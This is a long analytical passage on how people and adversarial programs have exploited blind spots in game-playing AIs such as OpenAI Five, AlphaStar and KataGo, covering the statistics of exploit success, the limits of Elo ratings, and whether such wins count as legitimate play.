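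A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. This team had therefore probably found a way to win most of its games, especially since it kept using the same method. A member of OpenAI's team listed learning from game to game among humans' advantages over Five. OG had tried parts of the same plan a week earlier, but it had only two games to get them right.

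Split-pushing is also a normal strategy between humans, and the team had to keep it up for a whole game against opponents who fought better. It exploited a weakness in Five's style of play more than a single repeatable mistake, although the slow defence of the Ancient may have been a narrower blind spot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots with hand-written rules. That seems true of ordinary players, but a skilled team evidently could beat Five repeatedly.

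Brockman admitted that the scripted parts, such as buying items, were a weakness that training wouldn't remove. He thought Five could learn to deal with invisibility.

The restrictions probably helped the bots too. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Player.One adds that teams could not ban heroes, as they normally can. A commenter in nadipity's thread calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 teams of five, compared with more than 167 million for the full set. That left people far fewer combinations with which to try to confuse the bots.

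OpenAI had tried training with 25 heroes, but its bots did not reach a professional level with the new ones in time. It argued that more training could solve this, and it may be right, but players in the arena faced only the version with fewer heroes.

OpenAI retired Five from competition afterwards, so nobody found out whether training against split-pushing would have stopped the strategy from working. A new version trained from scratch that summer won more than 98 percent of its games against Five. Because the two bots had similar training, those results are little help in judging how the new version would have done against people who avoided fights.

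### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units. Players can't see most of what the opponent is doing unless they send units to look, and every type of army is weak against some other type.

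DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes two private matches, each of which the bot won 5–0. The first was against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally played Zerg but used Protoss for this match. The second, in December 2018, was against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

AlphaStar was a group of networks, and DeepMind used a different one for each game of a match. MaNa therefore could not assume that a mistake he noticed in one game would reappear in the next. He said the match had made him realise how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

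MaNa played a livestreamed rematch against a new version on 24 January 2019. The December networks could see everything their units could see across the whole map at once. The new version had to move a camera, as people do, and could see details and give orders only within the camera's view. It had trained for seven days, while the league that produced MaNa's earlier opponents had run for 14.

AlphaStar started well and built a large army of Stalkers, fast units that shoot from a distance. MaNa used a flying transport called a warp prism to drop a few Immortals in AlphaStar's base. Immortals are slower than Stalkers but strong against them. AlphaStar turned its army back to defend, but MaNa picked up his units and flew off before it could catch them. When the army left again, he came back.

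Each drop risked only the transport and its passengers, but it occupied nearly all of AlphaStar's army. Meanwhile, MaNa kept building Immortals at home until he had enough to win an open battle. A good human player would probably have left a few units behind or built something that could shoot down the transport. A viewer in a discussion thread started by gwern wrote that AlphaStar "cannot deal with warp prism drop harass".

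TechSpot's *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* credits MaNa with recognising the weakness during the game and exploiting it. The repeated retreats support this account, but one game isn't enough to tell how often the plan would have worked. MaNa also had experience from five earlier losses, though to other networks.

Many viewers blamed AlphaStar's loss on the camera. DeepMind replied that a version with the camera was almost as strong as one without it, and that both exceeded 7,000 on its internal rating scale, well above MaNa's estimated level. But those ratings came from games between AlphaStar networks, so if none of the networks made repeated drops, one could earn a high rating without learning to stop them. The shorter training and the camera could each have contributed to the loss, and we can't tell from this game how much each mattered.

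### Training bots to find each other's weaknesses

For the next version, DeepMind made the search for weaknesses part of training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a bot trained by ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it may learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, by which time it has forgotten how to play against rock.

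DeepMind therefore trained 12 networks together in what it called a league, and regularly saved frozen copies of them as extra opponents. All 12 networks started by imitating human games, which gave them a range of strategies that they would have been unlikely to find through random experimentation.

Three were main agents, one for each race, which had to beat everybody. They played about half their training games against past members of the league, chosen so that the most difficult opponents came up most often. The chance that agent A would face opponent B was proportional to

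$$(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B])^p$$

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and a main agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays about 71 percent of these games against the opponent it usually loses to and 1 percent against the one it nearly always beats. A strange strategy that works therefore gets a lot of attention even if only one member of the league uses it.

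Three more networks, the main exploiters, trained only to beat the main agents. They were like the adversary that beat KataGo, except that the main agents, unlike KataGo, learned from their losses. Once an exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or had run out of time, DeepMind saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its original, human-like state. It then had to look for a weakness again, often in a different way.

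The other six, called league exploiters, looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat. They too could win with a plan that would fail against an opponent prepared for it.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these additions in a simplified setting, on one map and with Protoss only. Main agents trained on their own reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the chess rating formula, the gain of 284 points corresponds to an expected score of about 84 percent against the version without exploiters.

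Over the full 44-day training run, the main exploiters became less successful. This suggests the main agents had fewer weaknesses, though the exploiters may have missed the ones that remained. In Go, repeated adversarial training stopped the attacks used in training but left KataGo open to new ones.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a later paper, reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, which had no such goals. This gives some support to the less favourable reading, since DeepMind's exploiters had probably missed weaknesses that a more directed search could find.

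### Anonymous games on the public ladder

In 2019, DeepMind tested its three finished agents on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The agents viewed the game through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, limits that a professional player had approved. After an earlier version had played 60 games, each finished agent played 30 under anonymous accounts. All three ranked above 99.8 percent of rated players.

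People still won games. The ratings come from a formula that gives the probability of a win as the normal distribution's value at the rating difference divided by 568. It implies these chances for a player rated 5,500:

| AlphaStar's race | Its rating | Human's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 9% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 17% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 28% |

These wins may not have involved any exploit. The opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and few would have met the same agent often enough to find and test a weakness. When players identified the earlier version after 50 games, DeepMind cut that test short. It then spread the final games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to recognize.

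The test was therefore almost the opposite of OpenAI's arena, where everyone knew the opponent and could return with a better plan. Vinyals and colleagues state that their conditions did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. In October 2019, DeepMind published comments from MaNa, who found the new version's games compelling but said that, as a professional, he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

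## Why the exploits win only part of the time

MaNa could still see weaknesses in AlphaStar late in 2019, but a player who knows about a weakness may lose most games anyway. The weakness leads to a win only if the player reaches the right kind of position, the engine evaluates that position incorrectly, and the resulting gain is large enough to decide the game.

### Three chances multiplied together

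Let R be the chance of reaching the position, M the chance that the engine then misjudges it until it can no longer save itself, and C the chance of turning the gain into a win. The chance of winning by the exploit is

$$P = R \times M \times C$$

A player who succeeds 80 percent of the time at each of three stages wins only about 51 percent of games through the exploit. Some players could also win by ordinary play. An amateur has almost no chance of doing so against a top Go engine, but Kramnik might have won games against Deep Fritz in 2002 without exploiting anything.

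This formula is easiest to apply to Pelrine's 15 even games against JBXKata005. FAR AI reports that he captured the ring in every game, so R × M was 15/15. He won 14 of the games, so C was 14/15 and P was 93 percent.

Fifteen games are too few to pin down his true rate. A player who wins each game with probability p will win at least 14 of 15 with probability

$$15p^{14}(1-p) + p^{15}$$

Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 68 to 99.8 percent (the exact 95 percent interval). A player who wins 68 percent of the time has only about a 2.5 percent chance of winning at least 14 of 15 games, and one who wins 99.8 percent of the time has only about a 2.5 percent chance of losing any. Even 15 captures in 15 games are compatible with a true capture rate of 78 percent. These calculations assume that Pelrine's chances stayed the same throughout, though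 he may have improved with practice.

Against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary won 41 of 50 games. Wang and colleagues found that in five of the nine losses, it had trapped the ring and could have forced a win, but a mistake let the ring escape. It therefore reached a winning position in 46 games, or 92 percent, and won 89 percent of those.

For most human players, only the final results are available:

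| Game and engine | Weakness | Who used it | Counted result | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, JBXKata005 | Misjudged rings of stones | Kellin Pelrine | 14 wins in 15 games | Retraining made later KataGo networks harder to beat this way |
| Go, KataGo of December 2023 | Misjudged large rings | Kellin Pelrine | 1 win in 3 attempts | Further retraining, with no published human test since |
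| Chess, Deep Fritz (2002) | Missed slow, long-term gains | Vladimir Kramnik | 2 wins in 8 games | Better engines |
| Chess, X3D Fritz | No plan in a locked position | Garry Kasparov | Single game | Better engines |
| Arimaa, Ziltoid | Vulnerable to anti-computer play | Max Manual | 2 wins in 3 games | A stronger program, Sharp |
| Shogi, AWAKE | Dropped a bishop into a trap | Chikara Akutsu | Single game, after an amateur's win (anecdote) | The match ended |
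| Poker, Claudico | Rounded bets, limped with weak hands | Four professionals | Ahead by 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 80,000 hands | Libratus replaced it |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | Poor defence against split-pushing | One public team | 10 wins in a row (method from a press report) | OpenAI retired the bot |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Sent its whole army after small drops | MaNa | Single game | A new version with different training |

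One win in one game is compatible with any true win rate from 2.5 percent up. The true rates may also be lower than those in the table, because people are more likely to report a win over an engine than a failed attempt.

### Getting the right position

An exploit can depend heavily on reaching a position that the engine misplays, as two games by the professional Go player Ryan Li show. Li played against the transformer-based engine that Tseng and colleagues built. In the first game, he chose the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner. The engine misplayed it, and Li kept his lead to the end. The researchers asked him to avoid the sequence in the second game, and he lost.

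Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness. Its developers fixed it by starting some training games from positions in the sequence, but Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions. Two games are too few to prove that the opening made the difference, but the results are what the formula would predict, since the human has to win by ordinary play when R is zero.

Li could not count on getting the Flying Dagger, because both players have to choose it. A ring is easier to bring about, since the engine tends to surround weak stones. But a ring needs space, and the original adversary built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12×12.

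The attacker may also need a very exact position. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 KataGo using the ring with a fixed inner shape. KataGo had 512 visits in the game he won, but it chose the same losing move in the critical position even when given 4,096. Pelrine's difficulty was building that position, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attack has further subtleties they did not identify.

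### Whether the engine still goes wrong

Extra search can save an engine even after the attacker has reached the position the exploit requires. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each the last position from which it could still have won. KataGo found a correct move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

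These positions came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The finished version had trained against much more search. In a sample of 25 wins by each version, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The attack had partly adapted to the additional search, which helps explain why its win rate fell so slowly as KataGo's visits increased.

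Much simpler attacks fail once KataGo searches even a little. One of the team's test programs played random legal moves as near the edge as possible. It won 45 percent of its games as White against KataGo without search, usually because of White's bonus points, but had little success once KataGo used four visits.

An exploit may also work against only one program. The gift adversary won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 KataGo network with 512 visits, but none against the 2022 network or the transformer engine, even when they used only four visits. Wu had found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the adversary probably failed against the 2022 network because it couldn't steer the game into them.

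A ring attack's success against one engine is a poor guide to how well it will work on another, even when both misjudge rings. The last adversary from the nine rounds of attack and defence won 36 percent of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The ring adversary trained against the December 2023 network won only 5 percent against the nine-round engine.

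Finally, the developer may repair the weakness while people are still exploiting it, as happened with Libratus. Suppose an exploit earns 100 chips per hand for the first three days of a 20-day match, and the developer then removes it. If the players otherwise break even, their average over the whole match is 15 chips per hand.

### Turning a gain into a win

In most games, the engine is still much stronger than the human after an exploit gains the human an advantage. Kramnik led Deep Fritz 3–1 in 2002 but only tied the match, after a blunder and an unsuccessful attack. A slow plan in chess often wins a pawn or a better position, but the human must then play accurately for a long time. A player with a 2 percent chance of losing the advantage on each move keeps it for 30 moves only about 55 percent of the time.

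Capturing a large ring in Go is much more decisive because it can change the score by so many points that the engine has no realistic chance of recovering. Even so, one of Pelrine's 15 captures was not enough to win the game.

The adversary has more trouble finishing the attack than Pelrine does, because its search predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not look ahead. In the five positions where it missed a win against KataGo at a million visits, it found the right move when the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's search. Simulating ten visits for each reply was enough in two positions, but one needed 100,000.

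In poker, an exploit can earn money on average and still leave the player behind, because luck affects results so much. The professionals' lead over Claudico was less than twice the typical error from luck. At the same win rate, they would have needed about 93,000 hands, rather than the 80,000 they played, for their lead to reach twice that error. With an advantage of 0.02 big blinds per hand, they would have needed nearly two million hands. In a game with only wins and losses, a player who wins 55 percent of the time needs about 400 games for their lead over an even score to reach twice the typical error.

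### What a low success rate still shows

An exploit that usually loses can still be evidence of a blind spot, but the formal measure of exploitability does not register it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) writes the exploitability of a strategy σ as

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau, \sigma) - v$$

Here, u(τ, σ) is the average result of an opponent who plays strategy τ against σ, and v is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In Go, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each side plays Black half the time, v is 0.5. The adversary's win rate of 97.3 percent against KataGo at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473, out of a possible 0.5. The adversary's win rate against ELF OpenGo is 3.5 percent, which is below 50 percent, so by this measure it doesn't show that ELF OpenGo is exploitable.

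The adversary's 3.5 percent win rate against ELF OpenGo is far more than would be expected from its ordinary play, which is at about the level of a novice. Even if a novice could beat ELF OpenGo once in 1,000 games, which is a generous assumption, the chance of winning at least five games out of 142, as the adversary did, would be about one in 2.5 million. Luck is not a plausible explanation, so ELF OpenGo must have a weakness that the adversary can sometimes exploit.

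A low win rate may also be enough if the attacker can keep trying. Someone with a 5 percent chance per game has about a 64 percent chance of winning at least once in 20 games. The amateur who beat AWAKE for a cash prize needed only one win.

Attackers may also win rarely because they lack skill. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained attackers against versions of Solly from different stages of its training. The attackers won about 1 unit per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. Solly had probably become harder to exploit, but the researchers treat their figures as minimums because a better attacker might win more.

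### Does a 3.5 percent win rate imply professional strength?

One of the authors of the Go study used Elo ratings, the system behind the chess formula given earlier, to explain why 3.5 percent was a remarkable result. Turning the formula round gives the rating gap that corresponds to a given score:

$$D = 400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{0.965}{0.035}\right) \approx 576$$

The world's top Go player had a rating of about 3,828 at the time. The author estimated that someone 576 points lower, at about 3,250, would rank in the top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so winning 3.5 percent of games against it should require at least that strength. But the adversary had lost to the author, a novice, so he concluded that ELF OpenGo must have a flaw.

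That conclusion is sound, but the rating does not measure how well the adversary plays Go. Five wins in 142 games are compatible with a true win rate of about 1.2 to 8 percent, so the rating gap could be roughly 420 to 770 points. A larger sample would narrow this range but not solve the main problem, which is that Elo gives each player a single number for skill.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, spell out what this assumes. For any three players, the odds have to multiply:

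$$\frac{P_{AB}}{1-P_{AB}} \times \frac{P_{BC}}{1-P_{BC}} = \frac{P_{AC}}{1-P_{AC}}$$

If player A beats player B three times for every loss, and B does the same against player C, then A should beat C nine times for every loss. This is often a reasonable approximation when all three players win through general skill. It fails when one of them wins by exploiting a particular opponent's blind spot.

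The adversary's win rate against KataGo is a poor guide to its strength against other opponents. It won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo, which puts it 623 points higher by the Elo formula. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo, with 4,096 visits, has a rating of about 5,124, on a scale where the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. The adversary would then have a rating of about 5,750, and a human rated 3,877 would beat it only once in roughly 47,000 games. In fact, a novice won both of his published games against it.

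Even for ordinary play, ratings become unreliable when they depend on a long chain of comparisons. Wang and colleagues estimated the rating of a copy of AlphaZero that had never played a human at 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on which weaker program they used as a reference. That range is wider than the 576-point gap in the argument about ELF OpenGo. Much of it probably comes from uncertainty about the reference programs, and the team acknowledges that such estimates depend on skill carrying over from one opponent to the next.

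Elo can also rank players wrongly when there is no exploit. Suppose A beats both B and C 55 percent of the time, while B beats C 95 percent of the time. A is the only player favored against both others. But if each pair plays the same number of games, B wins 70 percent overall and A only 55 percent, so Elo ranks B first.

One remedy is to give each player two numbers, u and v. Bertrand and colleagues then estimate the chance that player i beats player j as

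$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)}}$$

If every player has the same v, the model works like Elo. If three players' pairs of numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, each player beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such a model can describe an exploit only if its data include games against the vulnerable engine. A 17 kyu program's games against other opponents would not have revealed that it could beat KataGo.

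### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle of wins as a sign that their adversary program was exploiting KataGo rather than playing better Go. They found that the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary. Game theorists call such results non-transitive.

A few games can't establish a cycle, because one lucky result can produce a false one. *Game Arena* (2026) ranked language models on their results in Werewolf, a party game in which players have secret roles. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full set of games contained none. The evidence for the cycle in Go is much stronger, because the adversary's win rate against KataGo and the adversary's novice rank are each based on at least 1,000 games.

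This cycle is a problem for an influential idea proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), that cycles are common among players of middling skill and become rare near the top. Beginners can beat each other with styles that happen to match up well, while at the highest level a better player should beat a worse one whatever their styles. A plot of a game with skill on the vertical axis and the number of cycles as the width would look like a spinning top.

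"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, the players use their early moves as a code to identify which strategy each is following. A table agreed in advance then determines which player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof gives little evidence about how common cycles are among strong players.

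Czarnecki and colleagues tested nine games and found the predicted shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found it in online chess games from 2019 and 2020, partly by counting three-way cycles. But ordinary online players face many opponents, so their games probably wouldn't include a strategy that someone had developed to beat one particular player and that loses to nearly everyone else.

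In a simplified version of the theory, Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into layers so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. All the members of a cycle must then belong to the same layer. KataGo, the adversary and a novice would have to share one, so the layers don't measure skill in this case. The theory could still hold if cycles disappear only near perfect play, since KataGo may still be far from it. But then an AI can be much stronger than any human without being close to perfect play.

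Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer engine and a comparable convolutional one at many points during training. They found that as training progressed, both became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original ring adversary.

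## Whether exploiting a blind spot is legitimate play

People who argue about these wins are often answering different questions: whether the rules allow the exploit, whether using it is sporting, and what the win proves. The trap that Akutsu set for the shogi program AWAKE was legal, but its developer thought a professional shouldn't use it. The win proved that AWAKE had a serious weakness, but not that Akutsu would have won a normal game.

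Most of the disagreement about these exploits is over sportsmanship and what the wins are worth. The exploits seldom break the rules. Pelrine placed one stone per turn, the poker professionals bet amounts that the game permits, and Nagase's decision not to promote his bishop was legal even though Selene couldn't process the move.

### Any legal move is fair

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts rules against this because without them there would be no golf. Suits distinguished players from cheats, who want to win but ignore the rules, and from triflers, who follow the rules but don't try to win. Someone who uses the ring attack follows every rule of Go and tries to finish with more of the board, so by Suits's definition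 he is a player rather than a cheat or a trifler, and his wins count as wins at Go.

David Sirlin, a game designer and former fighting-game tournament player, defends exploits more bluntly in *Playing to Win* (2006). He criticises players who lose because they follow rules that aren't in the game. Such a player might call it "cheap" to use the same throw over and over. Sirlin would tell him to learn the counter if there is one, and to use the throw himself if there isn't.

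Sirlin does accept some bans, but only when officials can enforce them, players can tell exactly what they cover, and the tactic is strong enough to ruin the game. A ban on the ring attack would do badly by these standards. The engine builds the ring itself, rings also occur in ordinary games, and nobody could say at which move a normal fight had turned into a forbidden one. Games between people don't need the ban either, since a competent human can stop the attack.

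Preparing for a particular opponent is also normal in serious competition. A participant in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a match against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He would study Carlsen's games with a computer, and if it found a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings, he would play it. He argued that the win would still be his own, as it would if the idea had come from a friend or a book.

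These arguments are weaker when the opponent is an engine that can't learn during the match. Sirlin expects the losing player to go away and find the counter, which makes both players better. A person who lost a huge ring of stones would probably be suspicious of the next one. JBXKata005, the bot that Pelrine played on KGS, kept falling for the same attack and lost 14 of 15 games. Pelrine's wins were legal, but only one side could adapt, so most of the competition that Sirlin values was missing.

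### Understandings that the rules leave out

Fred D'Agostino argued in *The Ethos of Games* (1981) that the written rules are only part of a game. Basketball's rules forbid most physical contact, but players and referees tolerate a good deal of it, and they largely agree on how much. D'Agostino calls such conventions for applying the rules the game's ethos. A player can violate the ethos without doing anything the rulebook clearly forbids.

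AWAKE's developer has a reasonable complaint, because people who follow a match between professionals and programs may expect professional shogi, not a trap borrowed from an amateur. Akutsu's unease about the trap suggests that he recognised this expectation.

People and engines have played each other seriously for only a few decades, and the conventions vary between events. OpenAI invited visitors to beat its one-on-one Dota 2 bot by any means, so a player who lured its creeps around the map broke no convention. The same tactic might have annoyed the audience at an exhibition match.

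It is also unclear who is let down when a player exploits a blind spot. AWAKE dropped its bishop because it rated that move highest, and it had no expectations about how Akutsu would behave. Only its developer, the organisers and the spectators could feel that Akutsu had broken an agreement. If they wanted him to avoid known traps, they could have written that into the conditions.

### Whether the winner showed skill at the game

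Some philosophers of sport care more about the skills a game is supposed to test than about its conventions. Robert Simon's *Fair Play* (1991) describes good competition as a mutual quest for excellence in which each side gives the other a worthwhile challenge. J. S. Russell's *Are Rules All an Umpire Has to Work With?* (1999) applies a similar idea to refereeing. In an 1887 baseball game, a player who had just scored got in the catcher's way so that a teammate could score too. The rules forbade interference by base runners, and he was no longer one. The umpire disallowed the second run anyway, and Russell thinks this was right because officials should interpret rules to protect the game's skills.

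Nicholas Dixon's *On Winning and Athletic Superiority* (1999) distinguishes winning from being the better athlete. A refereeing error or a stroke of luck can produce a proper winner who was not the better player that day. Leslie Howe's *Gamesmanship* (2004) deals with legal but dubious ways of gaining an advantage, such as trying to upset an opponent. Howe tolerates mild forms, which may test an opponent's composure, more than she tolerates a strategy that replaces skill altogether.

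Ke Jie's opinion of exploits is close to Dixon's. In the livestream that 凤凰网 reported in August 2026, he called exploiting a bug in the engine a less impressive way to win than relying on real strength. He was still shaken that the kind of AI that had beaten him so easily could lose to such foolish-looking play. But he also claimed that he could have beaten AlphaGo this way, which suggests that he would have had no scruples about using an exploit. That is consistent with his thinking that such a win is worth less.

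Morse was harsher in his interview with Lantz. He said it would have been "lame" for Shin Jin-seo to use the ring attack in their 2026 match, because anyone could do it and people want to see Shin play KataGo "for real". He called hunting for an engine's mistakes "kind of rude" and "not really about Go", and said he would find it just as uninteresting to hunt for flaws in Shin's play. He also finds such attacks boring because they work only until someone retrains the engine.

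Morse is wrong that anyone could do it. Even Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the retrained KataGo with one version of the attack. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its readers probably couldn't beat the engine themselves, and recommends the method only to people with good basic Go skills. The attacker needs ordinary Go skills to keep his own groups alive and count liberties correctly in a complicated fight. In that fight, the amateur judges the position better than the engine.

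Still, Pelrine's attack includes moves that would be poor against a sound opponent, since his loose encirclements relied on KataGo not responding to them. Shin also prepared for KataGo, but the long corner sequence he memorised for game 2 would have been good against any opponent. If skill at Go means finding moves that work against good replies, Pelrine's wins show less of it than Shin's do.

Strong players don't always hold themselves to that standard. A professional who gives an amateur several handicap stones has to play moves that an equal would refute. KataGo's handicap mode does the same, and nobody calls it unsporting. In poker, adjusting to an opponent's weaknesses is a large part of the skill. Lantz says that someone who plays perfectly against a drunk tourist is playing badly, because a perfectly balanced strategy wins less money than it could. The professionals who punished Claudico's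 weak hands and rounded bets were doing what good poker players do against people. Such adjustments matter less in Go, where players generally expect to win by finding better moves.

### A test of the machine

A compromise is to treat exploits as fair tests of an engine but not as displays of skill at the game. Engine developers often welcome such tests. According to Morse, people on the Computer Go server on Discord, a chat service, are excited when somebody finds a position that KataGo misreads, because they can train it on that position. Wang and colleagues gave Wu records of their adversary's games for the same purpose.

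Giving the adversary access to KataGo's own network is a sensible way to look for mistakes in a test. Any referee would stop it in a tournament between people, where it would be like reading the opponent's mind. The adversary's 97.3 percent win rate is therefore a measurement of KataGo, not a sporting result.

Pelrine's games are different, because he played without a program's help. A computer discovered the idea, and a person had to make it work.

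The participants in the Carlsen discussion disagreed about how much this matters. One doubted that someone who found a winning line by querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times would really have beaten him. The other answered that nobody can memorise every variation, so the computer has to supply something general that a person can apply to many positions. He said that chess players call such things tactics or strategies, and that playing chess consists of applying them. But he conceded that if two silly opening moves gave Carlsen a stroke, a player who used them would not have beaten him at chess. He thought the simplicity of the trick mattered, regardless of the strength of the computer that found it.

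This suggests asking how much of the game is left to play once a person knows the trick. The amateur who exploits a ring still has to play most of a difficult game. The trap that beat AWAKE needed only a good opening setup, though Akutsu would have had to win the rest of the game if AWAKE's developer hadn't resigned. Selene failed as soon as it met a move it couldn't process, so its defeat is the closest of the three to the imaginary stroke. Describing exploits only as tests is therefore fair to Selene's defeat but too dismissive of Pelrine's wins.

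### The game that KataGo lost by passing

The first attack that Wang and colleagues found is the hardest to judge, because the scoring program gives the win to one side and human players give it to the other. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a V100 chip, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker secures one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and leaves a few stones there that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo has far more territory and passes. The attacker passes too, which ends the game.

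Gleave and colleagues explain that the program begins scoring by removing stones that are certain to be dead. A stone qualifies only if the opposing stones around it would be safe even if their owner passed on every turn for the rest of the game. KataGo's loose framework doesn't meet this standard, so the attacker's stray stones stay on the board. Each player then scores their stones and the empty areas that touch only those stones. An empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player.

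Suppose each side has 50 stones on the board. Black, the attacker, surrounds 40 empty points in the corner, and 12 of its 50 stones are stray stones in White's area. The other 221 empty points form one connected region that touches both White's stones and the stray black ones.

| | Black, by the computer rules | White, by the computer rules | Black, if the strays are dead | White, if the strays are dead |
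|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones | 50 | 50 | 38 | 50 |
| Surrounded points | 40 | 0 | 40 | 233 |
| Bonus for moving second | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Total | 90 | 56.5 | 78 | 289.5 |

Under the computer rules, Black wins by 33.5 points. Two human players would agree that the 12 stones were dead and remove them, and White would win by 211.5 points. If they disagreed, they would play on until the stones' status was clear or ask a referee.

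Many Go players were unimpressed. In the discussion thread *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one wrote that KataGo had correctly treated the stones as dead and would have gained nothing from another move. Under Japanese rules, which count surrounded territory but not stones, an unnecessary move would even lose it a point. Another said that he might as well invent a rule that five stones in a row wins, then claim to have beaten KataGo. On this view, the researchers had changed the game, and KataGo had won under the rules it was built for.

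Some critics objected more specifically that KataGo had trained under different rules. Its training rules did not require a player to capture dead stones inside territory that met a strict safety standard. One critic thought this explained the result, but withdrew the claim after checking the definition. KataGo's territory in these games didn't meet the standard, so it would have lost under its training rules as well.

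Others suspected that KataGo had passed early because of an optional courtesy setting, which makes it more likely to pass when a game against a person is nearly over. But Wang and colleagues had switched such features off.

One of the researchers answered in the thread that they had "a genuine exploit of the KataGo policy network", the part of the program that proposes moves. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, so it had the information it needed. KataGo's search provides stronger evidence. With enough visits, the search finds that passing loses, and KataGo plays on. If KataGo had been playing to win under human scoring, extra search would have given it no reason to change its move.

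The search finds the mistake because two passes end the game, and the program can calculate the result of a finished game exactly instead of relying on the network's estimate. KataGo could then capture the stray stones without losing points under these rules, because each stone it adds fills a point that would have counted for it anyway.

Critics still object that the attack hardly matters in practice. KataGo's creator reported that he could get the network to make the mistake without search, but that even a tiny amount of search prevented it in the positions he tried. *Pass attack*, a page of games from the project, puts the attack's limit at around eight visits, though the researchers had at first claimed success against 64. Few people use KataGo with as few as eight visits. At that setting, the attacker won 88 percent of its games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15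 percent when it ignored that search.

One participant also questioned whether KataGo had been "trained to avoid" the mistake. The rules used in the tests were the most common in its training, but its creator estimated that they made up a few percent of it, or perhaps 10 to 20 percent counting nearly identical rules. Positions in which an early pass loses must have been much rarer. Teaching the network to recognise them would use some of its capacity and might annoy human opponents by making KataGo slower to pass. Another participant, ChristianKl, thought KataGo deserved praise for behaving as its human users would want.

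Gleave and colleagues reply that KataGo has no built-in model of how people play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. They add that the flaw may have survived for years because it didn't affect human games. If people had been able to win this way, somebody would probably have found and fixed it.

The researchers are right that KataGo's network made a real mistake under rules it had been given, but the critics are right that the mistake reveals little about how KataGo plays with a normal amount of search. The attacker won under those rules. It would not have won by the conventions of human Go, because a person in KataGo's place would have gone on playing and captured the stones. The attacker also showed no skill at Go. FAR AI lists two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat the attacker by 314.5 and 253.5 points.

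The ban on early passing, which the researchers added as a repair, created a new weakness. Sometimes two groups are locked in a standoff called a seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones. In one such position, the ordinary KataGo passed and went on to win by 8.5 points, while the version with the ban had to play into the standoff and lost by 25.5. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary that regularly set up this situation, but it lost to the ordinary KataGo. The critics' accusation against the passing attack would be fair here, because the adversary beat a rule that the researchers added themselves, and the result is almost no evidence about KataGo.

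The ring attack largely ended the argument about scoring, because it wins by capturing KataGo's stones, and a human referee would declare the same winner as the computer.

### Whether the engines are still superhuman

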